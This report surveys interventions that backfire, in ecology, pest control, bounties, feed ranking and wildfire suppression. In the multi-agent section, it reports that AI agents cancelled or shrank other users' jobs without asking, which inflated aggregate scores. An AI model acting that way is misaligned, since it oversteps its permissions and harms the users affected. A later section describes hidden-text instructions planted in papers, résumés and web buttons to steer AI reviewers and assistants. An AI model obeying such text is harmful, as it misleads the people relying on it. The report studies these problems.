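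Within months, a group that included a manager from the Tasmanian parks service published a rebuttal, *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, 2009). They argued that four things had probably helped the rabbits: weaker virus control, plentiful food after 20 years of plant recovery, the loss of the cats, and a run of mild autumns.

Supplies of the virus became irregular in 1999, and the manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000. That batch expired in April 2002, but rangers kept using it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The original models recorded the virus only as present or absent, so they couldn't show a gradual weakening.

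Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had been on the island for about 60 years when people introduced rabbits in 1878, and the rabbits spread anyway. Between 1956 and 1978, with cats present and no virus, there were 50,000 to 150,000 rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of those then on the island. But at 19.3 young per breeding female, 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 in a season.

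Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* (2009) that the cats had earlier failed to control the rabbits because they had plenty of seabirds to eat when the rabbits arrived. By 1997, most of the burrowing seabirds had gone, and rabbits had become the cats' main food.

They also re-ran their models for 1991 to 2006 with a measure of how much virus the rangers had released. Rangers infected rabbits by shooting them with air-gun pellets soaked in virus, and the parks service had counted the hits. Because the last batch had expired, the new models treated the virus as almost absent from 2003 onward. The loss of the cats was still associated with about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of population estimates and about 40,000 on the other. The coefficients correspond to 46% and 77% more rabbits.

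Bergstrom and colleagues described the virus's effect as small, but they based this on a questionable comparison. Their coefficient for the virus, −0.00034, appears to be the effect of a single hit, while the coefficient for cats, +0.165, is the effect of losing all of them. On those numbers, about 485 fewer hits a year would have helped the rabbits as much as removing every cat. The rangers' yearly totals were in the hundreds, so the virus may have mattered about as much as the cats. In the models that used the higher population estimates, the virus's effect wasn't statistically significant.

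The data cover 16 years, and the cats and the virus disappeared at nearly the same time, so no model could separate their effects well. There may not be a single answer, because predators can sometimes hold down a small prey population but not a large one. If the virus kept rabbits scarce enough for cats to control, losing either one would have let the population grow. Dowding and colleagues raise this possibility and say there is no evidence for or against it.

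Removing the cats probably contributed substantially to the rabbit increase but was not the only cause. Both groups agreed that the cats had to be removed. In 2000, grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in over 80 years, and other seabirds returned soon afterwards. But the rabbits severely damaged the vegetation, and Tasmania listed four of the island's plants as endangered. Calling the eradication a backfire would mean judging that the plants are worth more than the seabirds and that the rabbits' damage is hard to reverse.

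The 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus, but managers didn't know that production of the virus would stop. They also couldn't have removed all four species at once, because nobody yet had a method for eradicating rabbits and rodents from an island that large. Dowding and colleagues objected to treating the A$24 million as a cost of removing the cats, because the parks service had planned to deal with the other three species anyway. Most of the money was for bait and helicopters, which would have cost about the same with cats present.

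The Australian and Tasmanian governments agreed in 2007 to pay for removing rabbits, rats and mice together, with a budget of about A$25 million. Bad weather cut short the first attempt in 2010. In 2011 the team released a different rabbit virus and spread poisoned bait over the whole island by helicopter, and hunters with dogs then tracked down the last few rabbits. Years of searching found no survivors, and the authorities declared success in April 2014.

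The bait also killed more than 2,000 native birds, including giant petrels, gulls and skuas. Since then, tussock grass and Macquarie Island cabbage have grown back over slopes the rabbits had stripped. But brown skuas had come to rely partly on rabbits for food, and fewer have bred there since the rabbits disappeared.

### When every user has an AI agent

People who use AI agents often share a limited resource, such as a budget, a calendar or a market. An agent that gets more of it for one user leaves less for the others, so each agent could serve its own user well while the group ends up worse off.

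In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether groups do worse when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 simulated scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a budget for AI computation, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. In each scenario they compared a team, with one agent per user, with a coordinator, a single agent serving everybody. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

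The coordinator did better in every setting. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in the team could message each other.

| Setting | Score | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
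| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user always made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Only some of this was competition between agents doing their jobs. In the shared-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message only about half to two-thirds of the time. These are failures to serve the user at all, and better agents might not make them.

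Other behaviour was closer to an indirect effect. The GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score measured the total value of the work regardless of whose it was. A manager judging runs by that total would approve of interference that the affected researchers would object to.

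Several fixes worked, but none worked everywhere. Adding an agent to direct the others helped with the shared budget. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages did help. With that rule, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of previously failed cases, compared with 46% when it just tried again. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, more than the coordinator achieved.

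The scenarios guaranteed that people's requests would conflict, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The coordinator could also see everyone's requests at once. Strangers who share a booking system may not want one agent to see all their requests, and there may be no one with the authority to appoint it.

### Why a test on single users misses the problem

Paliskara and colleagues also ran some agents alone, each with one user and no competition. When eight or sixteen users shared the budget, teams did worse than these solo agents. A developer who tested only solo agents would have had no warning of this.

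A larger trial can miss the problem too. Suppose n people share a resource, and an agent gains its own user g but costs every other person c. A company gives agents to half of them and compares the two halves. Everyone loses c for each agent that belongs to someone else, so people with agents lose slightly less than people without. The measured benefit is

g + c.

If everyone gets an agent, the true benefit per person is

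g − (n − 1)c.

With 100 people, g = 1 and c = 0.02, the trial shows a gain of 1.02 for each user, but giving everyone an agent leaves each person 0.98 worse off. The trial is misleading because the agents also harm the people without them, which makes the users look better off by comparison. To detect the loss, the company would have to compare whole groups, for instance by giving agents to all the patients at some clinics and to none at others.

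### Pricing algorithms

German petrol stations provide some real evidence of this kind. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened to their profit margins. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the study inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors.

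Stations without local competitors showed no increase in margins after adopting the pricing software. In places with two stations, margins didn't change if only one had adopted it, but rose by 28% if both had. A trial at a single station would probably have shown no effect. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other. Because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

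The losers here were different from those in *Worse Together*. The station owners who used the software earned more at drivers' expense, so an owner judging it by profit would see nothing wrong.

American courts have mostly dealt with a different issue, whether competitors may use the same software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against guests who had sued Las Vegas hotels, holding that the hotels' separate decisions to license the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain trade. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to set current rents and from training its models on data less than a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. These limits would do little about the pattern in Germany, where petrol stations must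 report their prices to a public database, so an algorithm can respond to a rival without private data.

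## Targets that rebound, evolve or game the measure

Sometimes the trouble comes from the target of the intervention. A population can rebound because the survivors do better than before. It can also evolve, because the survivors pass on the traits that helped them survive. And if an intervention pays people to attack the target, they may game it by collecting the money without doing what the payer wanted.

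Anyone who counts the pests can see a rebound, but gaming is harder to notice because the reported figures improve while the problem stays the same or grows.

### Volterra's principle

Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and predators made up a larger share of the fish. When fishing resumed after the war, their share fell again. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with the Lotka–Volterra model, which this report used earlier for China's sparrows. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz, 2017) describes the model's history and critics.

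The same model applies to spraying a field. Let x be the number of pests and y the number of predators that eat them:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy.

Here a is the pests' growth rate without predators, b is how fast each predator kills pests, c is the predators' death rate without food, and d is how well predators turn pests into offspring. The predator population holds steady when dx = c, so the equilibrium number of pests is c/d. The pest population holds steady when by = a, so the equilibrium number of predators is a/b.

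Now add a poison that kills both at rate e. The pests' growth rate falls to a − e and the predators' death rate rises to c + e, so the new balance is

x = (c + e)/d and y = (a − e)/b.

With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5, d = 0.02 and e = 0.3, the pest rises from 25 to 40 and its predator falls from 10 to 7.

The pests increase only because the poison also kills their predators. A poison that killed only pests would leave the pests at 25 and still cut the predators to 7, because in this model killing pests just leaves less food for predators. These are long-run averages, so a farmer would see fewer pests right after spraying. If e is greater than a, the poison wipes out the pests.

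Few biologists think the model is realistic. Its pests never run short of food, its predators never get full, and small changes to the equations change how the populations behave. But Weisberg and Reisman's *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008) found the same result in several kinds of model, including simulations of individual animals. Räz then proved it for a general class of equations that allows for crowding among the pests. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Volterra's equations, though simplified models can agree and still all be wrong about a real field.

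### Planthoppers in Indonesian rice

The brown planthopper is a small insect that sucks sap from rice. It became a major pest in tropical Asia in the 1970s, when farmers were planting new high-yielding varieties and spraying them heavily. Indonesia's government encouraged the spraying and paid most of the cost of the chemicals.

Insecticide sprays killed the spiders and predatory bugs that eat planthoppers, but many planthopper eggs survived inside the rice plants. The young then hatched into a field with few predators. Entomologists call this resurgence. Peter Kenmore and colleagues documented it in Philippine rice fields in 1984, and DDT had earlier caused a similar resurgence of the cottony cushion scale in California.

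After another round of outbreaks, President Suharto banned 57 insecticides from use on rice in November 1986. The government phased out the subsidy over the next few years and began training farmers to look for predators before they sprayed. Insecticide use fell sharply and the rice harvest kept growing.

The ban isn't a clean test of Volterra's principle, because Indonesia introduced IR64, a rice variety with some resistance to planthoppers, at about the same time. Spiders also eat many other insects, so their numbers depend on planthoppers less than the model assumes. But if the banned sprays had been protecting the harvest, it would probably have suffered without them, and the field studies explain why the sprays weren't protecting it.

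### The green crabs of Seadrift Lagoon

A population can also rebound even when its predators remain, if its members keep each other's numbers down. Ecologists call it overcompensation when removing some of a population leaves it larger than before.

The best-documented case is the European green crab in Seadrift Lagoon, which is small, nearly closed and north of San Francisco. The crab is an invasive predator that costs the American shellfish industry about $20 million a year. Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues (2021) describe their attempt to remove it in *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*. They began trapping in 2009, when the lagoon had about 125,000 crabs. By 2013 they had cut the population to fewer than 10,000, but it rose to about 300,000 by August 2014.

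Adult green crabs eat young ones. The traps' mesh let small crabs escape, so the program removed mainly adults, and in 2014 a huge number of young crabs survived.

A standard fisheries model shows how this can happen. If A adults produce young in proportion to their number, and each adult also reduces the young's chance of survival, the number of surviving young is proportional to

A × e^(−kA),

where k measures how strongly each adult reduces survival. The number of young peaks at A = 1/k. Suppose a population starts at five times that level. Removing 80% of the adults then leaves about 11 times as many young, and removing 98% still leaves 2.7 times as many. Only a cut of more than about 99.3% leaves fewer young than doing nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a program can remove nearly all the adults and still make things worse the next year.

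Earlier reports of overcompensation in the wild, mostly from fish, lacked comparison sites. Grosholz and colleagues compared Seadrift with four nearby bays where nobody was removing crabs. None had a similar increase in 2014, so a good year for crabs along the whole coast is unlikely to explain the increase at Seadrift. Seadrift's crabs were also genetically distinct from those at five other Pacific coast sites, so the young had probably hatched in the lagoon.

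The researchers tested the cannibalism by putting one larger crab in a tank with five young ones for two days, in 81 trials. The larger crab had about a 50% chance of eating a young one when it was 4.75 times as wide, and about a 90% chance at 8.25 times as wide. Young crabs of similar size rarely ate each other, which explains why so many of them survived together.

Food may have helped too, since an unusually high share of females carried eggs in 2013. But the share was nearly as high in 2011, and no explosion followed in 2012.

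This is strong evidence for one event in one lagoon, and the rebound didn't last. The young of 2014 grew up and began eating the next generation, and with continued trapping the population stayed between 30,000 and 50,000 from 2015 to 2018, well below where it started. The program backfired in 2014, but the longer effort looks more like partial control. In UC Davis' *When ‘Eradicated’ Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*, Grosholz said people should aim less at total eradication and more at "functional eradication", keeping an invader scarce enough that it does little damage.

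The explosion in crab numbers was also easy to underestimate from the catch per trap, which was somewhat lower in 2014 than in 2009 because traps fill up and young crabs avoid crowded ones. The researchers knew the true scale because they had also marked and released thousands of crabs and counted how many they caught again.

### How much trapping is enough

Keller, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated integral projection model (IPM^2) to disentangle size‐structured harvest*, modelled how different amounts of trapping would affect green crabs in Drayton Harbor, Washington. They fitted the model to catches from 2020 to 2023 and projected the population 25 years ahead.

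| Traps set per year | Average number of crabs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 270 |
| 2,800 Fukui traps (the type used at Seadrift) | 239 |
| 2,800 minnow traps | 210 |
| 2,800 shrimp traps | 64 |

Light trapping, especially with Fukui and minnow traps, had little effect. Heavy trapping with shrimp traps cut the total crab population by about three-quarters and removed the largest crabs, but left more small crabs than no trapping did.

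The crab population in the model never surged as it did at Seadrift. One reason is that the model assumes young crabs arrive from the open sea in numbers that don't depend on how many adults live locally, so trapping can't eradicate them. Keller and colleagues think this assumption fits most of the Pacific Northwest, and that Seadrift is unusual because its larvae stay there.

Whether a shift to small crabs is an improvement depends on what people want to protect. Large crabs eat more Manila clams and adult oysters, so clam growers should benefit from the shift, but small crabs seem to damage eelgrass as much as large ones do. The model also has weaknesses. For example, it estimates trapping rates partly from an experiment at another site, and it fits the number of empty traps poorly.

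Experience elsewhere is mostly discouraging. *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean* (Burnett, Ohnstad and colleagues, 2026) reviews green crab control and finds that rebounds are common even after intensive trapping. Some places, such as the Lummi Sea Pond in Washington, have had enough success for a short-term ecological recovery.

### Bass that grow up faster

In 2000, Cornell University researchers began removing smallmouth bass from Little Moose Lake in New York's Adirondack Mountains to help the native fish, especially lake trout. They worked along the shore with electrofishing gear, which stuns fish so that people can net them. Matson reports in *Cornell research contains unexpected lessons for managing invasive fish* that they took up to a quarter of the bass each year.

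After seven years of removal there were more smallmouth bass than at the start, most of them immature. Zipkin, Sullivan and colleagues reproduced this increase in a model based on 54 years of data from a Canadian lake (*Overcompensatory response of a smallmouth bass (Micropterus dolomieu) population to harvest*, 2008). In the model, removal was most likely to increase the population when a few spawning adults could produce many young and the young survived well.

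The bass rebounded, as the crabs had, and they also evolved. Zarri, Kraft and colleagues (2025), in *Eradication efforts catalyze rapid evolution in an invasive predatory fish*, compared the DNA of bass caught between 2000 and 2019 and found large changes in three regions of the genome associated with faster growth and earlier maturity.

A bass that waits until age six to breed will probably leave no young if it is likely to die by five. The removal nearly doubled the yearly death rate, so genes for breeding early spread. Liam Zarri, who led the study, told WAMC (*Researchers find smallmouth bass are evolving, avoiding capture in the Adirondacks*, 2025) that the rebound came first, when young bass with less competition survived their first winter more easily. The bass then put more energy into early reproduction over the years.

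This timing means evolution can't explain the first increase. Evolution probably helps explain why the bass have stayed abundant after two decades of removal, but the study has no untouched copy of the lake to show how many there would be without it. The bass have also become quicker to flee from people than bass in other lakes. That could be learned, inherited or both.

The eradication failed, as headlines said, but it is less clear that it backfired. In Wired2fish's *Eradication efforts create mutant smallmouth bass*, Zarri says that the bass now weigh less in total than before, and that the small ones eat mostly invertebrates, leaving the minnows to native fish. Lake trout are growing faster. Matson gives a more mixed account, in which outcomes for the native species varied over 20 years and lake trout were among the slowest to benefit. The aim was to help native fish, and more small bass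 may well be better for them than fewer large ones, so the number of bass was a poor proxy for success.

The team followed the same procedure every year, and Pete McIntyre, who leads the research, told NE CASC's *Evolution in Fast Forward* (2025) that this predictability drives evolution. Stephanie Green, an ecologist outside the project, suggested to Scientific American (2025) that varying the timing and frequency of the culls could slow it. The Cornell team is considering this but hasn't yet shown that it works.

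### Pesticide resistance

Insecticides cause faster evolution, because they kill a larger share of each generation and a single gene can sometimes protect an insect. Suppose a spray kills 90% of ordinary insects and no resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects rises tenfold every generation. If one insect in a million is resistant at the start, half are resistant after six generations. With a spray that kills only 50%, this takes about 20 generations. Heavier spraying also spreads resistance faster in real pests, but they usually take longer than this because they mate with insects from unsprayed fields and resistance often harms the insects in other ways.

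Breeding resistant crops puts the same kind of pressure on a pest. Planthoppers couldn't feed well on IR26, an early resistant rice variety, but within a few years planthoppers that could feed on it became common.

The pests' predators rarely seem to evolve resistance too. According to UC Riverside, documented cases of pesticide resistance in natural enemies are scarce, and no single explanation accounts for this. If the pests are resistant and their predators are not, the spray kills only the predators. In Volterra's model, that leaves the pest at (c + e)/d, or 40 in the example, the same as a spray that kills both. The farmer still has the extra pests but no longer gets the brief relief after spraying.

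### The Hanoi rat bounty

Bass and planthoppers don't know that anyone is trying to reduce their numbers. People who work for a bounty do.

In spring 1902, French officials in Hanoi, fearing bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. Catches soared, but the rats in the sewers seemed as numerous as ever. The corpses piled up, so the officials started paying for tails instead, at one cent each, and opened the scheme to everyone. Soon people saw rats without tails running through the city, presumably left alive to breed. Some residents set up rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

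This account of the Hanoi episode comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the historian Michael Vann. The episode is a better example than the colonial cobra story, which may be a legend. But nobody counted Hanoi's rats, so the size of the final surge is unknown.

John and colleagues use the case to introduce proxy failure, their general name for Goodhart's law and its relatives. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects others according to a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for those it measures and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. In Hanoi, people could get a tail by killing a rat, which left one rat fewer, but they could also cut off the tail and release the rat, or farm rats, which added to their number. Sealing the sewers would have reduced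 the number of rats but earned no payment.

They argue that more complex systems contain more of these shortcuts, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. A measure can also stay informative under pressure if everyone inflates it by about the same amount, as with school grades. A regulator that competes with others, such as a company that loses money when its bonuses reward the wrong work, has a reason to fix its proxy. Hanoi's officials had less pressure of that kind, though they did eventually end the rat bounty.

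The theory also claims that a measure can be gamed without anyone intending it. A peacock can evolve a showier tail without being healthier, and a drug can trigger the brain's reward signal without benefiting the body. That is a fair point about the mechanism, but intention makes a practical difference. Evolution needs many generations and variation that already exists, while a person who reads the rules of a rat bounty can be farming rats within a month.

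The theory also doesn't cover the crabs at Seadrift. The researchers wanted fewer crabs and measured the number of crabs, which was a sound measure once they allowed for the full traps. The action itself failed, and they ended up with more crabs.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Of the three responses, gaming applies most clearly to AI, because AI systems that score, rank and recommend affect people who want something from them.

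In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and family. It measured these by giving points for different kinds of engagement. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like earned one point, a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment 30. Because people also write long comments when they argue, posts that started arguments could score highly too.

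Publishers noticed the effects of the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that a divisive post about things white people say had done extremely well, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

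This evidence is direct, because the people who wrote the posts said what they had changed and why, but it is not very strong. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, politics was getting angrier for other reasons, and there was no comparison group. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true but doesn't answer the narrower complaint.

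The experiments on Twitter's feed described earlier mostly can't detect whether a ranking changes what people write, since they varied which posts some users saw while everyone else kept posting for the usual algorithm. If it does, even users with a chronological feed see the changed posts.

### Writing for an AI reader

Since then, people have started to write for language models that read on someone else's behalf. The crudest method is hidden text. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers from 14 institutions with instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews, hidden in white or tiny type. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI.

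Job applicants also use hidden text. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding it in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, put the share at 1%. The two companies have different applicants and probably count different things, so the real rate could be inside or outside that range.

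In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a similar trick aimed at AI assistants. Some websites have a button that offers to summarize the page with AI. The researchers found 31 companies whose buttons also sent the assistant instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it later. They counted attempts, so their figure is weak evidence of how often the trick worked.

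People often adapt to a measure without cheating. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people. Those who thought an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than those who expected a human. They were responding to what they believed the AI would score highly. An employer could therefore get a distorted picture of its applicants even if its software did not favor those traits.

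Developers can filter out white text fairly easily. They can't filter out a sincere-sounding applicant who has guessed what the software likes.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began the general mathematical treatment of this problem. It built on earlier work on people who change their data to get a better decision from a classifier. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts. For example, when a traffic app forecasts a jam, drivers take other routes.

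Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data changes nothing. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error once people had responded to that other model. A stable model and an optimal model can be different.

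Take an employer that predicts applicants' skill from how many relevant terms their résumés contain. Measure everything relative to the average. An applicant with skill q uses

x = q + wg

terms, where w is the weight the employer gives to terms and g is how much that applicant pads a résumé in response. Suppose padding varies as much as skill does and is unrelated to it. The employer predicts wx, and the average squared error, as a share of the variation in skill, is

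(1 − w)² + w⁴.

Before anyone pads, terms match skill exactly, so the employer sets w = 1. Applicants respond by padding, and the error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than ignoring the résumés. The employer retrains on the new data and lowers the weight to 0.5. Applicants then pad less, so the next retraining raises the weight to 0.8. The one after that lowers it to 0.61, and it eventually settles near 0.68, the stable model, with an error of 0.32. The optimal weight is lower, about 0.59, with an error of 0.29, so an employer that anticipates padding should give the terms less weight than fitting its own data would.

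Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best setting, and β is how strongly the slope of that error depends on the data and the parameters. In plain terms, people must not react too strongly. If they do, each retraining can overshoot further than the last.

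A stable model may still be bad for the people it scores. At the stable weight above, applicants keep padding, and the employer has no reason to change anything. The theory also treats all responses alike. If applicants respond to a test by learning the skill, the data shift just as they do when people cheat, but the employer gets better workers.

### Evolution and rebound without strategy

Simple reinforcement falls between strategy and evolution. Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. These users may never have thought about what the platform rewarded. Popular formats also spread because other users copy them, and accounts that don't suit the ranking lose their audience and give up. This resembles selection, though ideas spread much faster than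 genes, and in practice it is hard to separate from deliberate imitation.

Rebound without strategy is the weakest match between ecosystems and AI deployment. An AI system would have to suppress something in a market or on a platform, and the survivors would have to become more numerous than before simply because they had less competition. This could happen if a filter removed the biggest scam sellers from a marketplace and the smaller ones found more customers. But there doesn't seem to be a well-documented case in which the target became more common than before, or one that rules out scammers deliberately adapting. Showing this would require similar markets where nobody used the filter, like Seadrift's comparison bays.

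The closest documented effect is inside AI models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled single layers of a language model and found that later layers made up for part of the loss, even though nobody had trained the model to cope with such damage. This required no strategy. The rebound was weaker than the one at Seadrift, where the crab population rose in 2014 to more than twice its original size.

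## Early success that makes later failure larger

The trapping at Seadrift Lagoon backfired within about a year of its greatest success. Other interventions work for decades before they fail, and the long success can make the failure larger.

The idea depends on resilience, the size of shock a system can absorb without changing into a different state. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished whether a population persists from how steady its numbers are. A forest where small fires burn every decade isn't steady, but it may survive a drought better than one that hasn't burned for 50 years.

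*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes how managers make a system less resilient by making it steadier. The control works at first, and the agency then cuts research and monitoring to concentrate on controlling more efficiently. Businesses invest on the assumption that the control will last, and demand more of it. Meanwhile the system becomes less able to absorb a shock, and nobody is monitoring the decline. The paper's "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

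The theory doesn't imply that control always ends badly. Holling and Meffe, quoted in *The pathology of command and control* (Cox, 2016), wrote that society's control over nature "is undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". Cox also complains that the theory's main authors stated it informally and somewhat inconsistently, which makes it hard to test. The later failure can be larger only if the danger builds up while the control is working and the control eventually fails.

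### Why postponing damage can increase it

Suppose fuel in a forest grows by one unit a year, each fire burns all of it, and the damage equals the square of the fuel burned. A fire every 10 years does 100 units of damage, or 10 a year on average. A fire every 50 years does 2,500, or 50 a year.

| | Fire every 10 years | Fire every 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total damage after 49 years | 400 | 0 |
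| Total damage after 50 years | 500 | 2,500 |

For 49 years, anyone comparing the two forests would conclude that suppression was the better policy.

The result depends on how damage grows with fuel. If damage were proportional to fuel, both forests would average one unit a year and suppression would only change the timing. If every fire did the same damage however much fuel it burned, less frequent fires would reduce the average. If damage is fuel to the power p, a fire every T years causes average damage of T^(p − 1) a year, so postponing fires raises the average only when p is greater than 1.

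People's dependence on the control can be enough to make damage grow faster than linearly with time. Suppose fuel and the property in the fire's path each grow by one unit for every year without a fire, and damage is fuel multiplied by property. Damage is then the square of the years since the last fire, even though it is proportional to fuel for any given amount of property.

### Spraying the spruce budworm

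The eastern spruce budworm is a native moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce. *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management* (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, 1975) explains its outbreaks in New Brunswick, Canada. Between outbreaks, birds and parasites keep the budworm so rare that it is barely detectable. Once the fir has grown back, a few warm, dry summers can let the caterpillars multiply faster than their enemies can eat them, and their numbers can rise more than 10,000-fold in three or four years. The outbreak collapses as the trees die. Because the budworm harms fir most, the share of spruce and birch increases, and the forest stays mixed.

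In 1952, planes sprayed DDT over 186,000 hectares of New Brunswick's forest to kill spruce budworm caterpillars. The spray killed up to 99% of them in some stands, but the outbreak kept growing and the budworm soon returned to the treated areas (Johns, Bowden and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy*, 2019). Researchers then stopped trying to end outbreaks and aimed only to keep trees alive. By 1993, planes had treated 97% of the province's 6.2 million hectares of forest at least once (Natural Resources Canada, *Q&A*, 2023).

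Insecticide spraying significantly reduced defoliation during the last spruce budworm outbreak in New Brunswick, according to Gray and MacKinnon's *Historical spruce budworm defoliation records adjusted for insecticide protection in New Brunswick*. But by keeping trees alive, spraying also preserved the budworm's food. Holling and colleagues argued that it had kept the forest on the verge of an outbreak over a much larger area than before. This mechanism differs from pesticide resurgence, in which pests rebound because the spray kills their predators.

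The forest industry therefore depended on spraying that might have to stop. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) reports that during the three-year study, court rulings on liability and new findings about side effects made the sprays a political problem. The managers had also wanted to reduce the stock of standing timber to a more productive level, but the analysis showed that it was already badly depleted.

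### Did spraying make the outbreaks worse?

The evidence that it did is weak. The spray program ended after budworm numbers had crashed in the early 1990s, so nobody found out what would have happened if spraying had stopped during an outbreak.

Large outbreaks are also much older than insecticides. In *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm Population Ecology*, Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues (2016) count at least eight in eastern Canada since 1700. In the 1980s the ecologist Tomo Royama re-analysed the New Brunswick data and found that budworm populations declined regardless of the trees' condition. He explained this by a slow cycle in which natural enemies build up after the budworm does and then reduce its numbers. If that is right, saving trees shouldn't prolong an outbreak much. Later work again gave food some role, and Pureswaran and colleagues conclude that no explanation is right in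 all its details. Holling's team had acknowledged having only rough information about natural enemies at low budworm densities and about how trees respond to losing needles, and its argument relied on both.

*An assessment of the impact of large-scale spraying operations* (1984), a study of about 1,000 sites a year in Maine, offers some support for Holling. It found that spraying often went with better conditions where the budworm had been common the year before, but with somewhat poorer conditions where it had been scarce. Managers choose where to spray, though, so conditions at the sprayed sites may have been going to worsen anyway. A New Brunswick official, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, knew of no conclusive evidence that spraying had prolonged the outbreak.

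Climate also makes the next outbreak hard to interpret. It began in Quebec in 2006, north of the 49th parallel, where the budworm had historically done relatively little harm, and models predict longer and more severe outbreaks in the north as the climate warms.

Since 2014, New Brunswick has tested a different kind of control, in which crews look for places where the budworm is starting to increase and treat them early with insecticides that affect only caterpillars. Natural Resources Canada says this has kept the treated area below 10% of its peak in the previous outbreak. That is encouraging, but outbreaks come roughly 35 to 40 years apart, so the program is still in the period when Holling and Meffe would expect control to look successful.

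### Putting out every fire

US firefighters stop about 98% of wildfires before they burn 100 acres (40 hectares) (Kreider, *Fighting every wildfire ensures the big fires are more extreme*, 2024). The other 2% account for about 98% of the area burned in a typical year (Civil Beat, *Most wildfires are put out quickly but that's causing more severe fires*, 2024).

Suppression can make later fires worse in two ways. First, unburned wood and brush build up, as in the example above, so a fire that escapes has more to burn. Second, firefighters can usually put out a fire on a cool, damp day but not in a hot, dry wind, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme ones. This second effect would occur even if fuel never built up. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, call it the suppression bias.

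In a simulation that separated the effects of suppression bias from those of fuel and climate, trying to suppress every fire made fires more severe and their ecological effects less varied. Burned area also grew faster than fuel or climate change would explain. Over a human lifespan, the bias had a larger modelled impact than either fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

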